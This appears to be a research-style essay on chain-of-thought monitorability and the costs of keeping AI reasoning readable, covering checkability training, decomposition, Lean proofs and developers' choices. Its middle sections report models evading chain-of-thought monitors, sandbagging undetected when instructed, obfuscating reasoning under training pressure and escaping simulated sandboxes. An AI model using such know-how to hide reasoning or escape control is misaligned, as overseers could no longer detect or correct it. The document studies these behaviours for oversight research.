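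The remaining concern is about rare statements. If 1.5% of episodes were affected, and a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and was marked down each time, this would happen in 15 of every million episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which appears to be a slip.) Neither the average reward nor a general monitorability score would show so small an effect, but the training might be long enough for the model to learn not to mention the subject. OpenAI knows how long the training was but treats the figure as commercially sensitive. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error had led the models to suppress something of this sort.

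A developer can describe its training sincerely and still be wrong. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI then found and disclosed that it had not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had come out on 5 March, before that disclosure. Given that error, "fairly confident" may be as strong a statement as OpenAI could honestly make about Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported errors that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering, which is a reason to give their other statements some credit.

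### Why checkability training breaks the rule

In the published form of checkability training, the verifier scores the same written steps the model uses to work out its answer. If those steps are the chain of thought, the method directly rewards the model for how its reasoning looks to a reader.

The problem about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father shows the conflict. Suppose the helpful prover writes two solutions that both reach the correct answer, 45. One explains that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. The other reads only "3, times 15, 45". Suppose also that the verifier gives the clear solution 2 and the terse one 0, for an average of 1. Under the reward that Kirchner and colleagues used, the clear solution earns 1 and the terse one earns −1. The task and the answer are the same, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the reasoning. A developer could satisfy the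 rule by giving both solutions the same reward, but that would turn the method back into training for correctness alone.

For this reason, OpenAI's statement about Astra is better evidence than its silence. If no significant part of Astra's reward depended on its chain of thought, OpenAI did not train it with the published form of checkability training, at least not on a large scale. OpenAI could still have used a version that applies only to the model's replies.

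Such a version is possible because current models reason in a separate chain of thought before they reply. The chain of thought could take any form, and the verifier would see only the problem and the solution written afterwards. In the notation above, the reward would depend on x and y but not on z, so the rule would hold. The reply would have to include an explanation as well as the number 45, since a verifier given only the number would have to solve the problem itself. Kim and Lee's translator also keeps to the rule, because the verifier isn't used to train the solver. With either design, an overseer who wanted to know what the model intended would still have to read the chain of thought, which nobody had trained to be readable.

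Keeping the verifier away from a model's reasoning may not protect the reasoning completely, because training on replies can also affect it. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes a simple test in which a model reasons about whether an object will set off a detector, then gives an answer with a brief explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation and checked whether it also became rarer in the reasoning, where it carried no penalty. As the note's title indicates, this can happen. Redwood's reviewer thought this effect could plausibly harm monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI did. Greenblatt suspected it in Anthropic's models in particular, because they do not separate their thinking sharply from their replies and sometimes think in the reply.

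Spillover would be most worrying in the sneaky role, in which the prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A model in this role would probably plan its error in the chain of thought, for example by deciding to multiply Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, and then write a solution that concealed the change. If the concealment spread to the chain of thought, the developer would have trained the model to remove signs of deception from the only place where a monitor could have found them. Using a separate copy of the model for the sneaky role would avoid most of this risk, as long as the developer did not train later models on that copy's reasoning.

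The other methods conflict with the rule only in some forms. MONA follows it if the overseer judges an agent's actions and their visible results, but not if the overseer reads the agent's thinking before deciding whether to approve. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted their model to decompose questions, which involves no reward. Training a model to write better subquestions would break the rule if a grader scored subquestions that were part of the model's chain of thought. A program written for a solver is part of the model's output, so a developer could reward it without breaking the rule.

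## What keeping a model's reasoning readable costs, measured on released models

OpenAI's researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" in two senses. In March 2025 they used it for what a developer gives up by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward to avoid teaching a model to hide bad intentions. In December 2025 they used it for something easier to measure, the extra computing or lost ability that comes with choosing a model whose reasoning is more informative to a monitor.

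### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a monitor, usually another language model, reads a record of what a model did and tries to predict something about that model's behaviour. The behaviour may be misconduct, such as cheating on a coding task, or harmless, such as relying on a hint.

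Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem solvable only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict behaviour that researchers can measure directly, such as whether a coding model cheated.

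Researchers can estimate how often a hint changes a model's answer, but they can't tell which individual answers it changed. In a made-up example, a model picks answer C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 80% with a hint that points to C. The hint must account for at least three-quarters of the C answers given with it, but any one of them might have been C anyway. Researchers therefore have to score the monitor over many attempts and drop questions on which the hint makes little difference. Those questions vary from model to model, so two models' scores may be based on different questions.

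Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the code for the score, called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves unflagged)

A monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models of 2025 to be fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, a set of questions that tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

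Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so the researchers used follow-up questions to get more reasoning. After a model had answered, they asked whether a hint had influenced it or whether it had done anything underhand, then gave the monitor the resulting chain of thought. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The follow-up questions helped less when the monitor saw only the model's replies to them, which suggests that the reasoning contained more relevant information than the replies. A developer could ask follow-up questions only about answers that look suspicious, to avoid generating extra reasoning for the rest.

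### A small model that thinks for longer

To measure the monitorability tax, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models.

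A larger model does more computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen inside the network without appearing in the text. A smaller model has to write more steps to reach the same answer, and a monitor can read those steps.

OpenAI plots the results as curves. The example below uses invented figures to show how to compare one pair of models. The monitor leaves 95% of innocent cases unflagged in every row, and catches 60%, 68% and 85% of the bad ones.

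| Option | Tokens written | Computing per token | Total computing | Problems solved | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, thinking briefly | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.57 |
| Large model, thinking longer | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 73% | 0.65 |
| Small model, thinking much longer | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 70% | 0.81 |

The small model solves as many problems as the large model thinking briefly, but uses twice as much computing. By Leike's formula, that is a tax of 100%. However, a developer willing to double its computing could also let the large model think longer. Compared with that option, the small model needs no extra computing but solves 3 percentage points fewer problems. In return, the monitor misses 15% of the bad cases instead of 32%.

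OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the lost ability, so a figure for the tax is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the alternative it turned down. In OpenAI's own results, ability fell slightly and monitorability rose much more.

Those results don't include waiting time. The small model in the example writes 20 times as many tokens as the large one does when thinking briefly. Even if it wrote each token five times as fast, a user would wait four times as long for an answer, which many customers would dislike more than a slightly higher price.

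OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fit the pattern of the others less well than expected, perhaps by chance. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training, and the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI trained these models for an experiment, so the results describe a choice that developers could make, not a loss of capability in any product.

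### Signs that readability might be free

For a while, the evidence suggested that ordinary training might make a model's reasoning readable enough to monitor, in which case developers would not have to give anything up for it. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company's explanation was that training for correct answers favours whatever reasoning helps to reach them, and gives a model no reason to disguise that reasoning as long as nobody penalises the reasoning itself.

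*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) examines the same effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. It reports that monitorability can rise even though the reward does not target it. It is less clear how far such a gain would spread beyond the training tasks. Earlier work discussed in the paper found that reasoning skills learned this way carry over unevenly, and that rarer kinds of task need their own training data.

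In March 2026, OpenAI tested controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. Models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. This is a further reason for optimism, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning when told to would probably struggle to shape it to fool a monitor.

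These results are compatible with a tax. In the two training runs, reinforcement learning did little harm to a given model's monitorability. In the model-family experiment, moving to a larger model could reduce monitorability at the same level of ability. If both findings are true, keeping reasoning readable required no sacrifice during one model's training but did require one from one generation to the next. OpenAI also warned that it had only two runs to go on, and that much more reinforcement learning might lower monitorability.

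### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did not fit the earlier pattern. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary from September 2026, quotes controllability figures from the model's system card. On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking successfully controlled 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, said that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. OpenAI had reported the opposite in March.

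In ordinary conditions, Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors largely because Astra needs fewer tokens to solve a problem, which also makes it cheaper and faster. When it reasons for longer, monitors recover much of the lost information. OpenAI also found that when Astra has information that a monitor is reading its chain of thought, it can shorten its reasoning disproportionately while doing something wrong, and it sometimes evades a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. When instructed to underperform on a test without getting caught, Astra could do so even against a monitor built to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if Astra tried it.

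The loss has limits. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem during another task, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI inferred that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that evasion is mostly a danger on tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference on the grounds that a model could write down harmless facts it needs for a forbidden plan while leaving out the plan itself. The chain of thought could then help the model misbehave without revealing the misbehavior.

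AISI's tests, which include models from other developers, point in the same direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than AISI had expected in its May report. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In a shorter assessment for Astra's system card, AISI had cautioned that its estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

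AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI gave explicit instructions, these tests do not measure how often models leave content out of their reasoning in normal use.

Another AISI experiment tested how well a monitor can catch misbehavior from a model's actions alone, which is what overseers would have to use if they could not rely on its reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If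 it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 0.36 × 45% = 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why the cause affects the price

In November 2026, OpenAI studied two abilities that could make monitoring harder. A model may be able to reason without writing anything down, or to control what its written reasoning shows. Some changes to a network's architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and so does lower perplexity before the model's later training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Reinforcement learning and training on text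 written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that better prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and urges all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This is a troubling link, since better prediction of text is the main thing that pretraining is for.

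In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a similar argument about the whole system. He attributes the decline partly to better pretraining and partly to models' growing skill at managing their own reasoning. He adds that models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they leave alone.

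Critics also suspect the architecture. Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique behind the press report that OpenAI was making its models reveal less of their thinking. The network processes the same text several times before writing the next token, so it can do more computation without putting it into words. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI believes the technique had little effect on monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt, because the decline in monitorability seems too large relative to the gain in general ability.

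*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small open models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with six and eight loops through the network instead of the usual four. With more loops, their reasoning became less monitorable on some tasks and hardly changed on others. A model that had received a user's guess was more likely to present it as an independent check on its own work, or not to mention it. The chains of thought stayed about as long on most tasks, so shorter text does not explain the change. The result makes the suspicion about recurrent depth reasonable, but it cannot show how much the technique contributed to a far larger model with a different design.

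Controllability is also an imperfect substitute for monitorability, as OpenAI acknowledges. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares the two across 12 models. The ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with lower monitorability, but the ability to add content or change the style of the reasoning was mostly associated with higher monitorability. Astra's jump to 60.9% is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show how many cases a monitor would miss.

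The cause determines what a developer would have to give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. If recurrent depth caused most of the decline, the developer would lose whatever performance that technique adds. If some accidental pressure during training was responsible, fixing it might require giving up almost nothing. But if monitorability falls because models are becoming more intelligent, a developer can keep it only by using a less capable model or finding another way to restore it, and the loss will probably grow with each generation. For this reason, OpenAI's own explanation is the worst of the possibilities, according to the commentary on Astra.

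One way to restore it might be an extra stage of training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a task x, a chain of thought Z and an output Y, with H standing for uncertainty, it can be written as:

I(Z; Y | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, Z)

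Suppose a model is equally likely to carry out a request or refuse it, which is one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between its reasoning and its action is one bit if the reasoning always makes clear which it will do, and zero if the reasoning reads the same either way. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to tailor its reasoning to one.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through shortening, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. In models without such damage, monitors became better at predicting unsafe replies. But the reward depends directly on the chain of thought, so a developer would have to relax any rule against training on reasoning to use the method. The developer would also need to know how the extra training stage affects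 a leading model's accuracy.

### Whether anyone pays

OpenAI already runs monitors that read its models' reasoning during training and when agents work inside the company. In October 2026, it described four automated layers. The first consists of probes that read the network's internal signals, and the others are a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. AISI says it is typical to use one leading AI agent to check another's actions and reasoning.

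A developer incurs the monitorability tax when it chooses a more monitorable option and gives something up as a result. Running a monitor costs money but doesn't incur the tax, because the monitor reads whatever reasoning the model produces and leaves the model unchanged. A company could run monitors on its least readable model without incurring the tax.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward counts as an oversight method that lowers accuracy, in the sense OpenAI used in March 2025. Nobody can say how much it lowers performance without a matching model trained with the chain of thought in the reward. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both broken this practice by accident.

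The limited depth of Astra's network is the closest thing to a design decision of this kind. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI uses much less recurrent depth than it could, partly to protect the chain of thought. When Pachocki gave his figure for the depth, he said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, which fits that explanation. But he did not say what a deeper version would have gained. Another commentator had expected depth to stay low simply because deeper recurrent networks are hard to train. If that is the reason, OpenAI may not have given up anything by limiting the depth.

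In a second decision, OpenAI chose not to offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without any reasoning. This leaves a monitor something to read, but that benefit looks more like a coincidence, since the company's stated reason was that the mode isn't worthwhile. Similarly, customers who pay for more reasoning effort want better answers, and the extra monitorability is a by-product. Astra's shorter reasoning, by contrast, lowers cost but gives a monitor less evidence.

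OpenAI wrote in December 2025 only that running a smaller model for longer "may become necessary" as models improve and the stakes rise. Its later promise not to accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit also concerns future models. During the dispute over Astra, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers in 2025 to weigh how their decisions affect monitorability. Weighing that effect is a weaker commitment than accepting a slower or less capable product to preserve monitorability. The grade for the trade that OpenAI measured is "not disclosed".

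## Parts of these methods that came back because they raise performance

No developer appears to have said it trained a released model with any of the four methods, but some techniques that companies use resemble parts of them. OpenAI reportedly trained models against a general-purpose grader. Anthropic's research product divides a question among agents that work in separate contexts. Both companies have published mathematical results with proofs that a computer can check. All three techniques can improve a model's work, whether or not they make it easier to oversee.

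### The universal verifier

In the summer of 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, The Information published *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*. Two people who helped develop o3, an earlier reasoning model, told its reporters that most of the gains OpenAI had announced disappeared once the model became a chat product. Researchers hoped that advances in reinforcement learning would help. The Decoder's summary of the article, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, mentions a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing.

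The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was relying more and more on this verifier and had also used it for an experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The verifier therefore probably played some part in GPT-5's training, but we can't tell from this how large a part. Other press accounts described one language model checking and grading another's answers using various reference sources, and said the technical details were unclear.

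The universal verifier is attractive because it can grade work that has no answer key, whereas checkability training needs tasks with known answers.

Checkability training also needs a verifier much weaker than the model. A developer that wants better answers needs the most accurate verifier it can get, if possible one with more tools or information than the model. Suppose a model writes two correct proofs, one of which skips half the steps. A strong verifier can fill in the missing steps and gives both proofs full marks, so training does not favour the complete one. A weak verifier can't fill them in and gives the shorter proof a low score, so the model learns to write out its steps. A small pilot in which Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only the verifier's score suggests that even a weak verifier may not be enough.

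The Decoder does not connect the universal verifier with OpenAI's prover-verifier research, and OpenAI does not appear to have done so either. Both come from OpenAI, have "verifier" in their names, and involve one model grading another, but that idea was already widespread in 2024.

Three of the researchers behind the olympiad model, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. None of them mentioned a universal verifier or prover-verifier games. Wei said earlier reinforcement learning had mostly used tasks with verifiable rewards, and the team first got excited about his technique because of progress on hard-to-verify tasks. That fits the press reports. But Brown said the next step was to bring the result into OpenAI's models more broadly, which would take time. GPT-5 came out only weeks after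 the olympiad, so it may have used an earlier version of the technique, or not much of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card says the reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which would be true with almost any grader.

Wei called the style of the model's proofs "a little atrocious" and said that the team hadn't worked as hard on readability, though it knew how to. Brown had studied mathematics at university but could not grade the proofs, and neither could Hsu. OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists, and the three who graded each proof agreed that it was correct. Checkability training aims instead for solutions whose errors a much less able reader can catch.

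Brown also recalled professors complaining that when earlier reasoning models had no answer, they would give a convincing wrong one, which the professors had to go through line by line looking for a flipped inequality. The sneaky prover made the same kind of mistake. The olympiad model more often responded that it had no answer, as it did on the hardest problem that year. People therefore have fewer wrong proofs to check, but those that remain are no easier to spot.

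The only part of checkability training that OpenAI may have kept is the use of a model as a grader. No public account mentions a verifier chosen for its weakness, a prover rewarded for misleading it, or a test of whether people could follow the results. The reports are reasonable evidence that the universal verifier existed, since staff described the same focus on hard-to-verify tasks. They do not show that OpenAI adopted an altered form of checkability training, so the method's grade for OpenAI remains "not disclosed".

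### Research agents with separate contexts

Decomposition is better documented publicly because the developer supplied the information. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, from June 2025, describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a customer's own documents. A lead agent analyses the request, makes a plan and launches several subagents to search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The subagents condense what they find and pass the most important parts to the lead agent.

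ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports Anthropic's finding that a system combining Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on internal research tasks. This must be a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100, Opus 4 alone scored at most 52.6 (100 ÷ 1.902).

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Leike's formula would give a tax of 1,400% if a developer needed that many tokens to recover a lost score, but Anthropic used them to get a higher score. Splitting up the work accounts for only part of the increase, because a single agent doing research would also use more tokens than a chat.

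Anthropic's Research system resembles factored decomposition, which the company's researchers had published two years earlier, but it separates contexts for a different reason. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted to keep hints in the question from reaching the subanswers. The Research system does so mainly to compress information. Several context windows can hold far more material than one, and the lead agent has to read only the condensed findings.

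Anthropic describes nothing that stops the lead agent from passing on the user's question. Suppose a user asks which of two drugs has worse side effects and adds that it is probably the first. No subagent sees that hint if the lead agent only asks for a list of each drug's side effects, but the hint gets through if it asks a subagent to confirm that the first drug is worse. Hints can also leak through in factored decomposition, but its designers measured the effect. Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar test of the Research system.

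One benefit of the separate contexts is closer to the original aim. Anthropic says they reduce path dependence, the tendency of early findings to steer the rest of a search. If one subagent goes wrong early, the others can still find evidence against its findings. This protects the answer from the agents' mistakes, but not from a slant in the question, because the lead agent still sees the question when it writes the answer.

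Scale seems to explain most of the gain. Token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, according to ZenML. To find out what isolation adds, Anthropic would have to compare its system with a single agent that used the same number of tokens, or with subagents that shared one context. The 2023 experiments included roughly the second comparison, and isolation lowered accuracy. Isolation may also lower the Research system's performance on some tasks. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says the system is less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as in coding.

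Outsiders can confirm some of this design. Willison (2025) wrote in *Anthropic*, a short weblog post, that he had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read the company's account. He had already reverse engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it hands certain research tasks to a subagent.

Anthropic's Research system kept the subquestions and separate contexts but left out the rule that a subagent must not see the original question. That rule is what made factored decomposition useful for oversight, so the system falls just short of "adopted in altered form". To withhold the user's wording from the subagents, Anthropic would only need to change the lead agent's instructions and test whether the change worked.

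### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to verify. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a simple program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic.

Checkability training tries to train a strong prover to write solutions that a weak verifier can check, and Lean can similarly check proofs written by a more capable model. Unlike a trained verifier, Lean's kernel applies the same fixed rules whoever wrote the proof and has no learned judgement to exploit, so a more capable model gets no advantage unless it finds a bug. Lean also guarantees that the conclusion follows from the written steps, as a solver does when it runs a program.

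On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, together with Lean proofs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains the most prominent result, a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. Its running time, leaving out smaller factors, is:

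n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is an unspecified polynomial in k. For fixed k, this grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

The formula shows that a correct theorem may be of little help with a practical question. The current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use n = 256. Someone who set poly(k) to 1 and took the logarithm to base 2 would get 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ operations, which might sound feasible. CIRG estimates that the real number of operations is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even for the smallest versions of the standards. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed and add security by increasing k. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now.

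The check also does not show that a formal theorem means what its readers think it means. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, points out that a Lean theorem can be formally correct without being equivalent to every claim in the accompanying papers. DeMillo links to a file on "departures" that Anthropic published with the proofs. Solvers have the same weakness when a program misstates the problem.

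Practical attacks can be tested more simply, by running them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which covers an earlier set of results, notes that anyone could run the code for Claude's attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and watch it recover keys from a weakened version. A claimed speed-up is harder to confirm when nobody can run the attack. The proof assistant Lean can help, but only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

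Statements are easiest to check when people wrote them down long ago. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved on paper in the 1990s. A separate program confirmed that Claude's statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, but a new result usually has no existing statement to compare against.

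Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Its main example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had a Lean version. This is only slight evidence that the Lean code kept errors out. If papers with and without Lean code were equally likely to contain errors, three independent errors would all fall in papers without it about 17% of the time (0.55³). If a single mistake ran through all three papers, the chance would be 55%.

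### Certainty without an explanation

A Lean proof can establish a result beyond reasonable doubt without helping people understand why it is true. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. It consisted of millions of lines of Lean with no accompanying paper (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

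Alpöge estimated that a written version of his proof would run to about 60,000 pages. He had let it grow after deciding that he couldn't make it readable, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The solutions from the correctness-only model in OpenAI's 2024 experiment also became harder to read, but people can know that Alpöge's result is right without following his proof.

Publishing a readable paper next to the Lean code does not fully solve the problem, because the two may contain different arguments. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved as long as its formal statement is right. But a mathematician who studies the paper is not studying the proof that Lean checked,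 much as someone who reads an unfaithful chain of thought is not reading the reasoning that produced the answer.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can close this gap in general. Mathematical prose is ambiguous, and they show that resolving its ambiguities faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case. A developer could still check individual translations or ask people to check them.

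Mathematicians disagree about how much the loss of explanation matters. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. DeMillo and Lipton go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge when people criticise it, generalise it and use it, and that masses of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires.

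The objection matters more to an overseer who wants to know how a model works or what it is trying to do than to one who only needs to know whether a result is correct, because even the Lean code shows only a finished argument. If the model wrote down its false starts, the sources of its ideas or anything it considered and left out, they are in its chain of thought. Anthropic published excerpts of Claude's thinking from the Fermat project, but the proof's validity does not depend on them.

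### Why developers use Lean anyway

Writing proofs in Lean takes a lot of computing. The Fermat project ran for 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens of output. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, so each took around 200,000 tokens on average, including failed attempts.

Anthropic writes that Lean "seems to help Claude prove novel results", because Claude can check its hypotheses with partial proofs as it works, much as it does with numerical simulations. The company gives no measurement of this effect. It describes Lean as a tool that Claude uses while working, and does not mention using Lean's verdicts as a reward in training.

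The project also made decomposition work on a very large scale. In early attempts, Claude's agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements from which agents choose what to prove next. A formal theorem statement has to define everything it refers to, so it can't depend on missing context as some subquestions did in the 2023 experiments. Lean also checks that the pieces fit together, whereas in factored decomposition the model could ignore its subanswers. The agents could know the final goal, but knowing it could not make an invalid proof pass.

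Machine checking therefore keeps more of the original research than the universal verifier or the Research system does. A strong model has to present its work in a form that a far simpler program can verify, and the result has to follow from the steps. Developers have left out the human reader. The best grade is "used around a released model", though for Fermat's Last Theorem Anthropic used an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

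### Do developers keep only the part that pays?

The universal verifier and the Research system fit the idea that developers keep the parts of a method that raise performance and drop the parts that lower it. OpenAI seems to have wanted a good grader and had no use for a weak one, while Anthropic wanted many contexts and didn't need to hide the question from them. But these examples became known because they were part of successful products or record results. A developer that quietly used a performance-lowering method on an internal model would not be among them, so they can't show how often developers drop the parts that lower performance.

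The idea also needs a narrower definition of cost. Anthropic was willing to use 15 times the tokens of a chat to get better research. Leike's measure converts lost scores into computing, but a company may pay for computing that raises its score above its competitors' and refuse to spend the same amount only to match them.

Lean fits this pattern less well, because developers accepted the restriction itself. In 2025, OpenAI's olympiad team avoided Lean. Brown said it had limitations and that the team wanted general-purpose reasoning, and Wei thought informal reasoning could deal with far more of the world than anyone could formalise. A year later, OpenAI was publishing Lean code with hundreds of its papers. If writing Lean makes models better at mathematics, then developers kept it because it raises performance. However, the Fermat project proved a theorem that mathematicians had accepted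 for three decades, so its direct product was a more reliable check, along with publicity and a demonstration of what Claude could do.

A clearer exception is OpenAI's policy of keeping the chain of thought out of the reward, which gives up an easy training signal.

Developers have also chosen less legible output when making it readable would have had almost no downside. Brown said that ChatGPT could rewrite the olympiad proofs more readably while keeping them correct. This is close to the translator that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a year earlier to avoid the legibility tax. Brown's team considered publishing the rewritten proofs but posted the originals for transparency.

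## The reasons developers gave, and how well they hold up

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly how much accuracy they thought these methods would lose and when a developer should use them. None appears to have said that their company tried one of the four methods in production training and dropped it because it reduced accuracy. Their comments are mostly forecasts, caveats in papers and replies to readers. These show fairly well what the researchers believed, but are only indirect evidence of why their companies acted as they did.

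### What the researchers said

Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), before most of the research on the four methods came out, that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. By his formula, a model that needs one extra attempt on one task in ten has a tax of that size. Businesses that build their own software on top of a model can switch suppliers easily, so he expected a small difference in cost to drive away many of a company's customers in the long run. Even a company without competitors would have a reason to avoid the tax, because customers value a weaker model less.

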